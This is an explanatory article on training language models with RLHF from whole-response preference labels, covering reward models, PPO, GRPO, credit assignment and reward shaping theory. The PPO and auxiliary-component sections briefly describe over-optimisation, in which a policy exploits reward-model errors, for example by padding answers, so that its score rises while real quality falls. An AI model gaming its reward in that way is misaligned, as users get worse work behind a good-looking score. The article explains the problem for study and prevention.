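# Reward models built from whole-response judgements and auxiliary components, without token-level labels

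## How a language model is trained from judgements of whole responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model, a program that writes text, to give answers that people like better. People read two or more answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores. Developers use RLHF when good work is easy to recognise but hard to define by rule, such as a helpful reply or a fair summary.

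The judgements concern whole answers, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training can only make particular tokens more or less likely. One verdict on an answer therefore has to become a signal for what may be hundreds of separate choices, but it doesn't show which of them mattered. Working out which tokens or steps were responsible for the score is usually called the credit assignment problem. Developers can address it by collecting finer judgements, down to labels on single tokens, or they can keep the cheap judgements of whole responses and add other components around the reward model.

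Researchers used the method on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers at OpenAI fitted a reward model to people's choices among four continuations of a text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same method for summaries. In 2022 Anthropic used it to train a general assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

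### From a comparison to a score

Suppose the model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and produces two responses, "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney". An annotator prefers the first. The request, the preferred response and the rejected response make one training example. The annotator's choice is a response-level label, meaning a judgement of a whole response.

Annotators often rank more than two responses at once, because one ranking yields many pairs and they only have to read each response once. In the InstructGPT project, they ranked four to nine responses to each request, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, because each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they treated all the pairs from each request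 as a single training example.

The reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers remove its last layer, which would pick the next token, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. Write r(A) for the score of the preferred response and r(B) for the score of the rejected one. Then:

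predicted probability that A wins = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −ln σ(r(A) − r(B))

If the Canberra answer scores 1.2 and the Sydney answer 0.2, the difference is 1. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers Canberra is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen Sydney, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.31. Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the rejected answer, here 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Once the difference has grown to 3, the predicted probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so further training on this pair changes the scores little.

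Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the annotator's choice equally well, so the zero point is arbitrary. Since annotators compare only responses to the same request, a different constant could be added to the scores for each request without changing the fit. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the overall level by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, only compare their reward-model scores with one another and attach no meaning to whether a score is above or below zero. This matters when dividing a score among words. Splitting 1.2 equally over the four words of the Canberra answer gives each word 0.3. If every score were 100 points higher, each word would get 25.3, though the annotators' preferences would be the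 same.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of how well a reward model predicts human preferences, is the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on the preferences of the annotators whose labels they were trained on and 69.6% on those of other annotators, which is close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. The score for a whole response is therefore a noisy measurement even before it is divided among tokens.

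Once trained, a reward model can score new responses without further labels. The InstructGPT project trained its reward model on rankings of responses to about 33,000 requests, then used that model's scores to train the language model on another 31,000 unlabelled requests.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for making decisions. Each decision is the choice of the next token, given the request and everything written so far. Training normally starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers, and developers keep a frozen copy of that model as a reference.

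The reward model judges the finished response, so the last token receives the score and every earlier token receives zero. This is called a terminal reward. If each word of the Canberra answer counts as a token, "The", "capital" and "is" receive 0 and "Canberra" receives 1.2. In this example the last word happens to be the one that matters, but the last token would receive the score even if the decisive word had come first, because the score is assigned when the response ends, regardless of which token earned it.

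The literature describes this set-up in two ways. Ouyang and colleagues call it a "bandit" environment, meaning a problem with a single decision. The model receives a request, produces a response and gets a reward, and the episode ends. This treats the whole response as one action, so the reward does not have to be divided among its parts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the reward also belongs to the entire summary, but the algorithm treats each token as a separate time step.

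The two views are connected because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An algorithm that makes a good response more likely, in proportion to its reward, therefore pushes up the log-probability of every token in it with the same weight. For a single response this is crude, since "The" gets as much credit as "Canberra". Over many responses the problem partly averages out, because "The" also begins the wrong answers while "Canberra" appears only in the right ones. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves a precise version of this idea for the average update. However, the average can take many samples to emerge, and the two most common training algorithms differ mainly in how they deal with the noise.

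### PPO: predicting the reward along the way

Both the summarisation work and InstructGPT use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO adds a value model, also called a critic, which estimates the expected final reward from an unfinished response. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of requests, and the reward model scores each finished response.
2. The algorithm charges each token a penalty for drifting from the reference model.
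3. The value model predicts, at every position in every response, the reward still to come.
4. The algorithm compares these predictions with the rewards that arrived and computes an advantage for each token: how much better the chosen token was than the policy's average choice at that point.
5. The policy raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, while the value model learns from its own errors.

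The penalty in the second step guards against over-optimisation, in which the policy trains so hard against the reward model that the score rises while real quality falls. A reward model is only an approximation fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and text unlike anything in that set may get a high score by mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual arrangement, with the score at the end of the response and the penalty spread across the tokens. In the notation of Rane and colleagues, slightly simplified, the reward at token t is:

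reward(t) = [score of the response, if t is the last token] − β × [log π(t) − log π_ref(t)]

Here π(t) is the probability the policy gives the token, π_ref(t) is the probability the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that after some training the policy writes "Canberra" with probability 0.8, while the reference model would write it with probability 0.5. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1.6), or about 0.05, and the reward at that token falls from 1.2 to 1.15. Each token gets its own penalty, but the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not the quality of the token.

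The value model provides information about quality at the level of tokens. Suppose, leaving the penalty aside, that at the start of training the policy writes "The capital is" and then names Canberra half the time and Sydney the other half. A good value model then predicts 0.7, the average of the rewards 1.2 and 0.2, at the beginning and after each of the first three words. None of these words changes the expected reward, so each can receive an advantage of zero. "Canberra" leads to a reward of 1.2 instead of the predicted 0.7, so it receives +0.5, while "Sydney" receives −0.5. The algorithm has thus identified the decisive word, although the only human input was a preference between whole responses.

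This depends on the value model's predictions being accurate, and early in training they often are not. PPO therefore usually computes its advantages with generalised advantage estimation, in which a parameter, λ, sets how much the advantages rely on the predictions and how much on the final reward. At λ = 0, each token's advantage depends on the change in prediction from one position to the next, as in the example. At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at its position, and all four words of the Canberra answer receive +0.5. Values in between pass some of the credit back to earlier tokens, with less for those further from the change in prediction. Raising λ avoids many of the value model's mistakes but makes the advantages noisier and locates credit less precisely.

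PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the batch. Once the ratio between them has changed by more than a set amount in the desired direction, commonly 20%, the token stops contributing to the update. Rane and colleagues point out that this "clipping" does not strictly bound the policy's total movement, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

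In the summarisation work, the value model was as large as the policy. The two shared no parameters, because updates to the value model could otherwise damage the policy early in training. Both that project and InstructGPT started the value model as a copy of the reward model, so its predictions about unfinished responses began from what the reward model had learned from annotators' judgements of whole ones.

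### GRPO: comparing responses with one another

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same request, and the group itself supplies the standard of comparison. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for the advantage of response i:

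advantage(i) = (score of response i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two responses in a group of four name Canberra and two name Sydney. The scores are 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the Canberra responses have an advantage of +1 and the Sydney responses −1. Every token receives its response's advantage. "The" gets +1 twice and −1 twice, which cancels, while "Canberra" gets only +1 and "Sydney" only −1. Comparing responses within the group does much of what the value model did in PPO.

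It could do so because the four responses share their first three words, but long responses seldom overlap this much. If a mathematical solution has seven sound steps and a mistake in the eighth, and it scores below the group's average, GRPO makes all eight steps less likely. The sound steps become more likely again only if they, or similar steps, also appear in responses that score well. *VeriGate* (2026) names this as a central limitation of GRPO. It also names another, which arises when all the responses in a group receive the same reward, so that every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. Exact ties are rare when a reward model gives finely graded scores but common when responses are marked only right or wrong, because every response to an easy problem may be right and every response to a hard one may be wrong.

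When a group has only two responses, as in the experiments of Rane and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how far apart their scores are. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 lead to practically the same advantages as scores of 1.2 and 1.1, so a slight and perhaps accidental preference of the reward model counts as much as a strong one.

GRPO keeps the clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, though DeepSeek's version applies the penalty as a separate term in the objective instead of subtracting it from the rewards. It removes the critic, which saves a lot of memory because, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes, the critic is typically the same size as the policy. DeepSeek used GRPO on requests for code, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering, which shows that developers consider it usable well beyond problems with checkable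 answers. Choosing between PPO and GRPO means deciding whether a learned estimate of each token's contribution justifies the memory needed for another large model.

### Labels on responses, steps, sentences and tokens

Labels can apply to units of different sizes. A response-level label records that response A is better than response B, or that the final answer is correct. A step-level label applies to one step in a chain of reasoning, such as a line of algebra. A sentence-level label might mark one sentence of a summary as unsupported by the source. A token-level label applies to a single token, such as one marking "Sydney" as the error in "The capital is Sydney". Fully labelling a 300-token answer of twelve sentences takes one judgement at the response level, 12 at the sentence level and 300 at the token level.

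A label can be more detailed and still apply to the whole response. For their evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate each response from 1 to 7 and also record whether it invented facts, ignored the instruction or contained violent content. These labels show what kind of fault a response has, but not where it occurs.

The models that learn from these labels have overlapping names and are easy to confuse. Lambert (2025) compares them in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on the field, and the table follows his distinctions.

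| Model | What it usually learns from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Comparisons of whole responses | A score for the finished response |
| Outcome reward model | Whether the final result was correct | The probability that the response is correct |
| Process reward model | Judgements of intermediate steps | A score for each step |
| Value model | Rewards that the current policy earns | The expected final reward from an unfinished response |

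A process reward model and a value model both produce numbers partway through a response, but a process reward model trained to judge correctness scores each step, while a value model predicts the final reward. Suppose a derivation contains a mistake in its third line and the policy is good at noticing and repairing its own mistakes. The process reward model should give the third line a low score, but the value model may still predict a high reward because the policy will probably recover. If the policy later becomes worse at repairing mistakes, the value model should predict a lower reward, but the third line's correctness score should stay the same.

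A model can also score units of a different size from those that people labelled. A developer can run an ordinary reward model on an unfinished response to get a prefix score after every token, although the model was not trained to score unfinished text accurately. Researchers can also train a process reward model without step-level labels, by having a policy finish the response many times from a given step and counting how often the result is correct. A paper can therefore have "token-level reward" in its title even if nobody labelled tokens.

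### The two jobs of auxiliary components

An auxiliary component is any extra model, scoring head, loss term or program that developers add to a reward model to improve its score or spread it across the parts of a response. A scoring head is a small output layer, so one network can have several and score accuracy and politeness separately, for example.

Some components improve the response score itself. A program can run the code in a response to check whether it works. A critic model, which is different from PPO's critic, can write out the faults it finds before the reward model scores the response. An ensemble of separately trained reward models can average its members' scores or lower the score where they disagree. However many components there are, the result is one number per response, called the composite reward. If the reward model gives 1.2 and a program deducts 0.5 for a broken format,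 the composite reward is 0.7, and the policy receives it at the last token as before.

Other components redistribute the score, splitting it over the response's tokens so that the parts add up to the whole. A component might give "The", "capital" and "is" 0.05 each and "Canberra" 1.05, which still sum to 1.2. PPO's value model has a closely related role, but it estimates advantages during training and leaves the reward on the same tokens. Redistribution changes the reward itself, so it can also be used with algorithms that have no value model.

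Scoring a response accurately and working out which tokens earned the score are separate problems, and solving one does not make up for failing at the other. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. A component that spreads its score faithfully across tokens will reward the padding tokens, so the policy may learn to pad faster than it would have from a single reward at the end of the response. A composite reward that corrects the bias avoids this, but the algorithm must still discover which of several hundred tokens made the answer good.

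Token-level labels could help with both problems, since they come from people and point to particular words. To be a good substitute, either kind of component would have to train a policy about as well as these labels do, cost less in annotation and computing combined, and still give a trustworthy signal when training rewards the policy for exploiting the component's errors.

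## What theory says about doing without token-level rewards

A reward model that scores only finished responses gives enough information to train a policy token by token, if training can average over enough responses. This result has a short proof and is the main theoretical argument for doing without token-level labels. However, the average can take thousands of responses to stabilize, and every error in the score carries over into it. The score also doesn't show how much each token contributed, which matters to anyone who wants to divide it among the tokens.

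### The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem

To improve a policy, a training algorithm estimates the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the expected reward rises fastest. It samples responses and gives every token in them a weight, which works like the advantage in PPO. Write ∇ log π(t) for the change in parameters that makes token t more likely after the same prefix (the request and the text written so far). Then:

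gradient = average, over responses, of the sum over all tokens t of Q(t) × ∇ log π(t)

Q(t) is the total reward that the policy can expect from token t onwards. If every token had a known reward, an algorithm could estimate Q(t) by adding up the rewards from t to the end. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues consider the case in which true token rewards exist but are unknown. According to their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, if the score of the whole response equals the sum of these token rewards, that score is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning one that is right on average.

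1. After any given prefix, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making one token more likely makes others less likely. Averaged over the tokens that the policy might choose, ∇ log π(t) is therefore zero.
2. It follows that adding a number to the weight changes nothing on average, if the number depends only on the prefix. Suppose the policy is about to choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney" with equal probability, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. Adding 10 to both weights adds +5 half the time and −5 the other half.
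3. The rewards of the tokens before t make up such a number. Nobody knows them, but they are fixed once the prefix exists.
4. Add them to Q(t). The new weight is the reward already earned plus the reward still to come, which is the expected score of the whole response, given the text up to and including token t.
5. The score of the response that the policy actually wrote is one random draw with that expectation, so it can serve as the weight.

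The unknown token rewards have dropped out, and every token in a response gets the same weight. He and colleagues conclude that GRPO and two similar algorithms, ReMax and RLOO, have a "token-level modeling capability", by which they mean only that the expected gradient is correct. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO cannot single out the decisive tokens within a response when it assigns credit. Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict, because the first concerns the average over all the responses the policy might write and the second concerns a single response.

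Most of the proof predates the theorem. Step 2 is the standard result that lets an algorithm subtract a baseline, a reference level such as the average score, without biasing the gradient. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) calls its own version a "standard identity", and *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the rule in one line, for a model that learns where to divide text into tokens. Textbooks usually apply the result in the other direction, starting from the total reward and removing the reward from before token t because it only adds noise. He and colleagues add that earlier reward back so that the weight becomes something a developer can measure. They also add the interpretation that giving zero reward to every token but the last is bookkeeping and doesn't imply that earlier tokens are worthless.

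The assumption that the score is a sum of token rewards is also easy to satisfy. A token's reward may depend on everything before it, so any score fits this form, for instance by placing all of it on the last token. It is harder to ensure that the score measures what people want, which the theorem assumes.

The algorithms that developers use also differ from the one the theorem describes, plain REINFORCE, which multiplies every token's update by the response's score. GRPO compares a response with a group average that includes the response itself, which shrinks the expected gradient to three quarters of its size in a group of four. A larger learning rate makes up for this. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is a bigger problem, because it inflates small differences in score. Errors in PPO's value model also bias its updates unless λ is 1, as He and colleagues acknowledge for the early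 stage of training.

### Merging scorers and sampling continuations

If only the total matters on average, a developer can add up scorers of different kinds. He and colleagues give this rule:

combined score = sum of all response-level scores + sum of all token-level scores over all tokens

Each scorer already includes its own weight. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are hard to divide among tokens, so they are scored for the whole response. Token-level scores come from the penalty for drifting from the reference model and from an error detector that marks an exact position. The developer adds these up first. He and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat the training algorithm as a black box and work on the reward model, adding auxiliary sub-models wherever these can measure something useful. For a model that questions patients before a diagnosis, they suggest scoring the probability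 that the conversation leads to the right disease, minus penalties for excess, repeated and irrelevant questions.

The developer could instead leave the token-level scores in place. Suppose a 100-token response gets 1.2 from the reward model and an error detector deducts 0.5 at token 40. After merging, all 100 tokens get a weight of 0.7. With the deduction left in place, tokens 1 to 40 get 0.7 and tokens 41 to 100 get 1.2, because nothing written after the error could have caused it. He et al. regard the two methods as theoretically equivalent, though they allow that leaving the deduction in place may help early in training. The expected gradient is the same, but merging lowers the weight of the last 60 tokens for an error that came before them.

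*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (October 2026) suggests that this matters in practice. It compares two algorithms, GDPO and MRTPO, that compute the same advantage for each of several rewards. GDPO gives every token the sum of these advantages, while MRTPO assigns each one to the tokens it concerns. On instruction following, with five to thirteen constraints per request, MRTPO scored 2.4 and 3.2 points higher on a test of constraints absent from training. On writing database queries, with three rewards, it scored 1.3 and 1.6 points higher. This fits the explanation that when all tokens share the same credit, most of the credit on a token comes from rewards unrelated to it, and that this share grows with the number of rewards. Merging is therefore a safe default on average, but it discards useful information when a component can already locate a fault. MRTPO's gains didn't require a full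 reference solution, only information that the checking programs already used.

He and colleagues also propose Token-Reinforced Policy Optimization (TRePO), a four-step algorithm that estimates the expected scores in the proof more closely than a single response can.

1. The policy writes a response, and the algorithm picks a set of positions in it.
2. From each chosen position, the policy writes several new continuations, and the reward model scores each completed response.
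3. The average of these scores estimates how well responses with that beginning turn out.
4. The change in the average from one chosen position to the next becomes the advantage for that stretch of text, and interpolation fills in the tokens between.

TRePO needs no value model, so it saves as much memory as GRPO, but it takes more computing time. For a 1,000-token response, sampling four continuations from each of ten evenly spaced positions would add 40 continuations averaging about 500 tokens each. This adds roughly 20,000 tokens and 40 more runs of the reward model.

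TRePO takes two shortcuts that weaken the theoretical guarantee. First, it reuses continuations from later positions when it computes the average for earlier ones. A token's baseline then depends partly on the token itself, which step 2 of the proof does not allow. Second, it varies the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, so some continuations do not follow the policy's own probabilities. He et al. left testing TRePO to future work. They cite an earlier algorithm, VinePPO, which also estimates values by sampling continuations. In a survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) notes that VinePPO improved on its PPO baselines on two sets of mathematics problems.

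### How many responses the average needs

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. For example, a response might have T tokens, with the policy choosing each one independently from two equally likely options. One option is worth 1 and the other 0, and the response's score is the sum of these values. The policy has one parameter per token, a logit that sets the probability of the better option.

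For one token, ∇ log π is +½ if the policy picked the better option and −½ if it picked the other. Subtracting the mean reward as a baseline makes the token's own reward +½ or −½ in the same two cases. The product is 0.25 either way, so a single response gives the exact gradient for this logit.

If the token is weighted by the total score instead, again minus its mean, the weight includes the other T − 1 tokens, each of which adds +½ or −½ at random. Their contributions to the gradient estimate average to zero, consistent with the theorem, but add noise with a standard deviation of √(T − 1)/4. For T = 101 that is 2.5, ten times the gradient itself. Averaging over n responses divides the noise by √n, so a relative error of 10%, or 0.025, requires (2.5/0.025)² = 10,000 responses.

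*OPPO* (2026) explains that an estimator that is the same for every token spreads the variance of the total reward across every position. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, identifies the same problem in early uses of REINFORCE for language models. In Zhang's formula, the total variance of the gradient grows with the number of actions times the variance of the score.

Training needs fewer than 10,000 responses, though, because the same batch updates all 101 logits and an update only has to point in roughly the right direction. With 100 responses, the noise in the whole update is about as large as the gradient, so the update points about 45 degrees away from the best direction but still improves the policy.

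The figure of one response for true token rewards also holds only if each token is credited with just its own reward. An algorithm that didn't know the choices were independent would have to add the rewards of all later tokens, in case the choice had affected them. The first token's credit would then contain as much noise as before. Token-level rewards automatically remove the noise from earlier tokens, but removing the noise from later ones also requires a good value model or an assumption about how far each token's influence reaches.

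A developer can also do much better without any token-level rewards by fitting token values to the scores, since each score is a sum of separate token values. There are 102 unknowns (the difference between the two options at each of the 101 positions, plus one constant), so the scores of 102 sufficiently varied responses determine them all.

| Weight on each token, minus its mean | Responses needed for 10% error, T = 101 |
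|---|---|
| Total score | 10,000 for every token |
| True rewards from that token onwards | 10,000 for the first token, 5,000 for the 51st, 1 for the last |
| The token's own true reward | 1 |
| Token values fitted to total scores | 102 to fit the values, then 1 |

The last row shows how an auxiliary component could make up for missing labels. It uses the same scores as the first row but adds an assumption about how those scores arise. No assumption that simple holds for real text, because the value of a word depends on the words around it. A component built on a false assumption would learn the wrong values.

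Sampling continuations, as TRePO does, helps when a few steps decide the result, and much less when quality builds up from many small choices. For the first of the 101 tokens, it would take about 20,000 continuations from before the token and another 20,000 from after it to reach the same 10% error, because each continuation contains a hundred more random choices. A single decisive step is much easier to find. Suppose a mistake in a derivation cuts the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 20%. With ten continuations from before the step and ten from after it, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, against a true difference of 60.

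More samples cannot correct errors in the reward model's score. If the model scores the worse of two options for one token higher, the estimate of that gradient converges to −0.25. With ten thousand responses, the policy is then nearly certain to learn the wrong choice. The theorem gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the reward model's score, which is the gradient of real quality only if the score is right.

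### General guarantees and worst cases

The idea of fitting hidden rewards to whole scores works well beyond the toy example. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a fixed dataset of trajectories (complete sequences of steps), each labelled only with its total reward. Their procedure finds step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible, then passes them to any algorithm that expects step rewards. They prove that the error in judging a new policy is at most of the order

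H^(3/2) × √(C/n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories and C measures coverage: how much more often the new policy reaches a given state and action than the policy that produced the data. The formula leaves out a factor for the variety of reward functions under consideration. Total rewards are then no harder to learn from than step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with H.

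The proof rules out errors in the fitted rewards that cancel in the data but reappear when a new policy combines the steps differently. For example, the rewards could be too high by 1 at one step and too low by 1 at the next. The proof uses states where many paths meet. If the errors before such a state varied widely, the errors in the totals of the trajectories passing through it would vary too, and the fitted rewards would fit the data poorly.

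Jia and colleagues acknowledge, however, that in a language model different token sequences never lead to the same state, because the state is the whole text so far. In the usual token-level set-up, coverage of single steps is therefore in effect coverage of whole responses, which can be exponentially worse. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the old policy did, it makes the whole response almost 14,000 times as likely. The guarantee is thus of little use for single tokens unless the reward model generalises across similar prefixes, which only experiments can establish.

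Even with good coverage, learning from total rewards takes more data than learning from step rewards. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that with one label per trajectory of H steps, learning a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. The corresponding lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε². Their hardest case has two actions per step and no uncertainty about what each action leads to, so the extra factor of H comes only from compressing H rewards into one number. Preferences between pairs of trajectories give the same dependence on H, up to constants. For a response of 20 steps, the extra factor is 20, so labelling only the result may still be cheaper overall if labelling every step costs more than 20 times as much.

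When the label is not a noisy sum, learning without step labels can take an impractical number of trajectories. Suppose a derivation is correct only if all H of its steps are correct, each step offers two choices, and the data come from random guessing. Ren and Xie prove that any method may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories. With 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and all the others are labelled "wrong". With step labels, one trajectory would reveal the right choice at every step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that when only the outcome is labelled, a learner can detect a faulty step only through its effect on the distribution of outcomes.

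A trained language model, however, does better than random guessing. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, about 36% of its 20-step derivations succeed, so the outcomes are informative. The exponential barrier therefore applies to problems that the policy almost never solves. On those problems, the theorem's gradient estimate is still unbiased, but it is nearly always zero.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learners that gather their own data. It gives an algorithm that needs on the order of H³/ε² samples when total rewards lie between 0 and 1, again with a factor for coverage. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require a number of samples exponential in d, the number of features behind the reward, while step rewards require about d²/ε². The paper also shows that fitting a reward model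 first and then exploring with it, the usual order in RLHF, can fail completely, because errors in the model may keep the learner away from the data that would correct them. These are worst cases, and typical tasks may be far easier, but they rule out any proof that whole-response labels are always nearly as good as finer ones.

### What the score leaves undecided

Training a policy is a different goal from finding each token's reward. Suppose a two-token response has a score of 1. Token rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both produce that score. Scores for other responses can determine the token rewards only if those responses contain the same tokens in different combinations and each token has the same reward wherever it appears. If a token's reward may depend on the whole prefix, no number of response-level labels can determine it.

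*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this ambiguity for several kinds of data. Two reward functions can produce exactly the same preferences between trajectories, in which case even infinitely many comparisons cannot distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, as is often the case when training a policy.

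The central result here comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Attach any number Φ, called a potential, to each state, and add to the reward for moving from one state to the next:

F = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition, known as potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that without further knowledge of the environment no other kind of addition is guaranteed to be safe.

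For text, with γ = 1 and a potential of zero for every finished response, the shaping terms added along a response cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(request). The total rewards of all responses to the same request shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In the two-token example, a potential of −1 for the prefix after the first token, and zero for every other state, turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). Because every prefix has only one history, any two ways of splitting the same response scores over tokens differ by such a potential. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the shaping theorem to justify splitting a score by the reward model's attention weights.

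In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed the related idea of return equivalence. Two decision problems are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Return-equivalent problems therefore have the same optimal policies. A redistribution that preserves every response's total reward meets this condition, even if a token's share depends on later text.

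Redistributing reward can preserve the optimal policy but still make learning slow. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected future reward is always zero, so that each token is rewarded immediately for all its consequences. They prove that each token's reward must then be the change in expected final reward from the previous token to this one. In the example from the previous section, the policy's expected final reward is 0.7 after each of "The", "capital" and "is", and its reward after "Canberra" is 1.2, so the optimal split is 0.7, 0, 0 and 0.5. A split of 5, 0, 0 and −3.8 has the same total and the same optimal policy, but PPO's value model would have to learn to offset the 5 before its advantages made sense.

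The four numbers 0.7, 0, 0 and 0.5 are the advantages from that example, with the initial expectation added to the first token. This agrees with a second result from Jia and colleagues, who prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Using the expected final reward instead can change the optimal policy. Each of the three introductory words would receive 0.7, so a policy could increase its total reward by writing a longer introduction. A component that redistributes a score should therefore reward changes in the expected final reward rather than its level.

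Non-identifiability is therefore less damaging than it first appears. A developer doesn't need to recover the true token rewards, if there are any, and can choose the split that is easiest to learn from. But choosing it requires good estimates of expected scores for unfinished text, which developers can't check directly with response-level labels.

### Credit as cause and effect

People who ask which step was responsible for a result often want to know whether the result would have been different if the model had done something else at that step. Zhang defines the causal credit of a step as the expected difference in final reward between the action taken and a stated alternative, starting from the same state and continuing in the same way. He proves that records of text, actions and outcomes may not determine whether this credit is positive or negative.

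The proof uses a small example that can be illustrated with an agent, a model that acts through software, choosing between repair commands 0 and 1. The agent always sees the same text before it chooses. A hidden status is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Some signal missing from the log leads the agent to choose the command that matches the status, and the repair always succeeds. In one possible world, command 1 always works and command 0 fails when the status is 1. Choosing command 1 over command 0 then raises the average success rate from ½ to 1, a credit of +½. In another world, command 0 always works and command 1 fails when the status is 0, so the credit is −½. The log is identical in both worlds, however large it is, because the agent never tries the command that would fail.

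Zhang's example is consistent with the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem. When a policy writes a response by itself, it draws each token at random with probabilities that depend only on the prefix. No hidden fact influences both the choice and the result, so comparing many sampled responses amounts to a randomised experiment. The problem in Zhang's example arises because a choice depended on something outside the log. The same problem can arise with records of people's work, or of agents whose memory or retrieved documents nobody stored.

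An experimenter can solve this problem by restoring the exact state before the step, running both the original action and the alternative, and letting both continue under the same policy and scoring rule. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the step's causal credit. In the repair example, this means resetting the machine, including its hidden status, and trying both commands. A step still has no single causal credit, because the credit depends on which alternative is tried and which policy continues.

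For ordinary text, the prefix is nearly the full state, so sampling continuations from it is a reasonable way to assign credit. Zhang warns, however, that feeding the text back into a model does not exactly resume the original computation, and that repeated runs can differ enough to add noise to token credits. He recommends measuring that noise by repeating branches that should be identical. If an agent has edited files or sent messages, the experimenter has to restore the environment as well as the text.

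Scores from value models, process reward models and AI judges do not identify causal credit on their own. Zhang treats them as predictions or proxies until someone checks them against real continuations or restored states. They may still improve training. Checking them requires extra runs of the model and a trustworthy response score, but no token-level labels from people.

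## Annotation studies: what finer labels cost and what they gain

People can mark a faulty sentence or reasoning step fairly consistently, often more consistently than they can choose between two whole responses, but they agree poorly on exactly which words are at fault. Training on finer labels produced a somewhat better model in one well-known experiment and made almost no difference in another. Finer labels also cost about four times as much per response in the study that allows the most direct comparison. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models or checking programs to produce them, which makes the labels cheap but introduces new errors.

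### How often people agree about whole responses

In the InstructGPT project, annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time on which of two responses was better. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had, so the preference was not limited to the people who had supplied the data.

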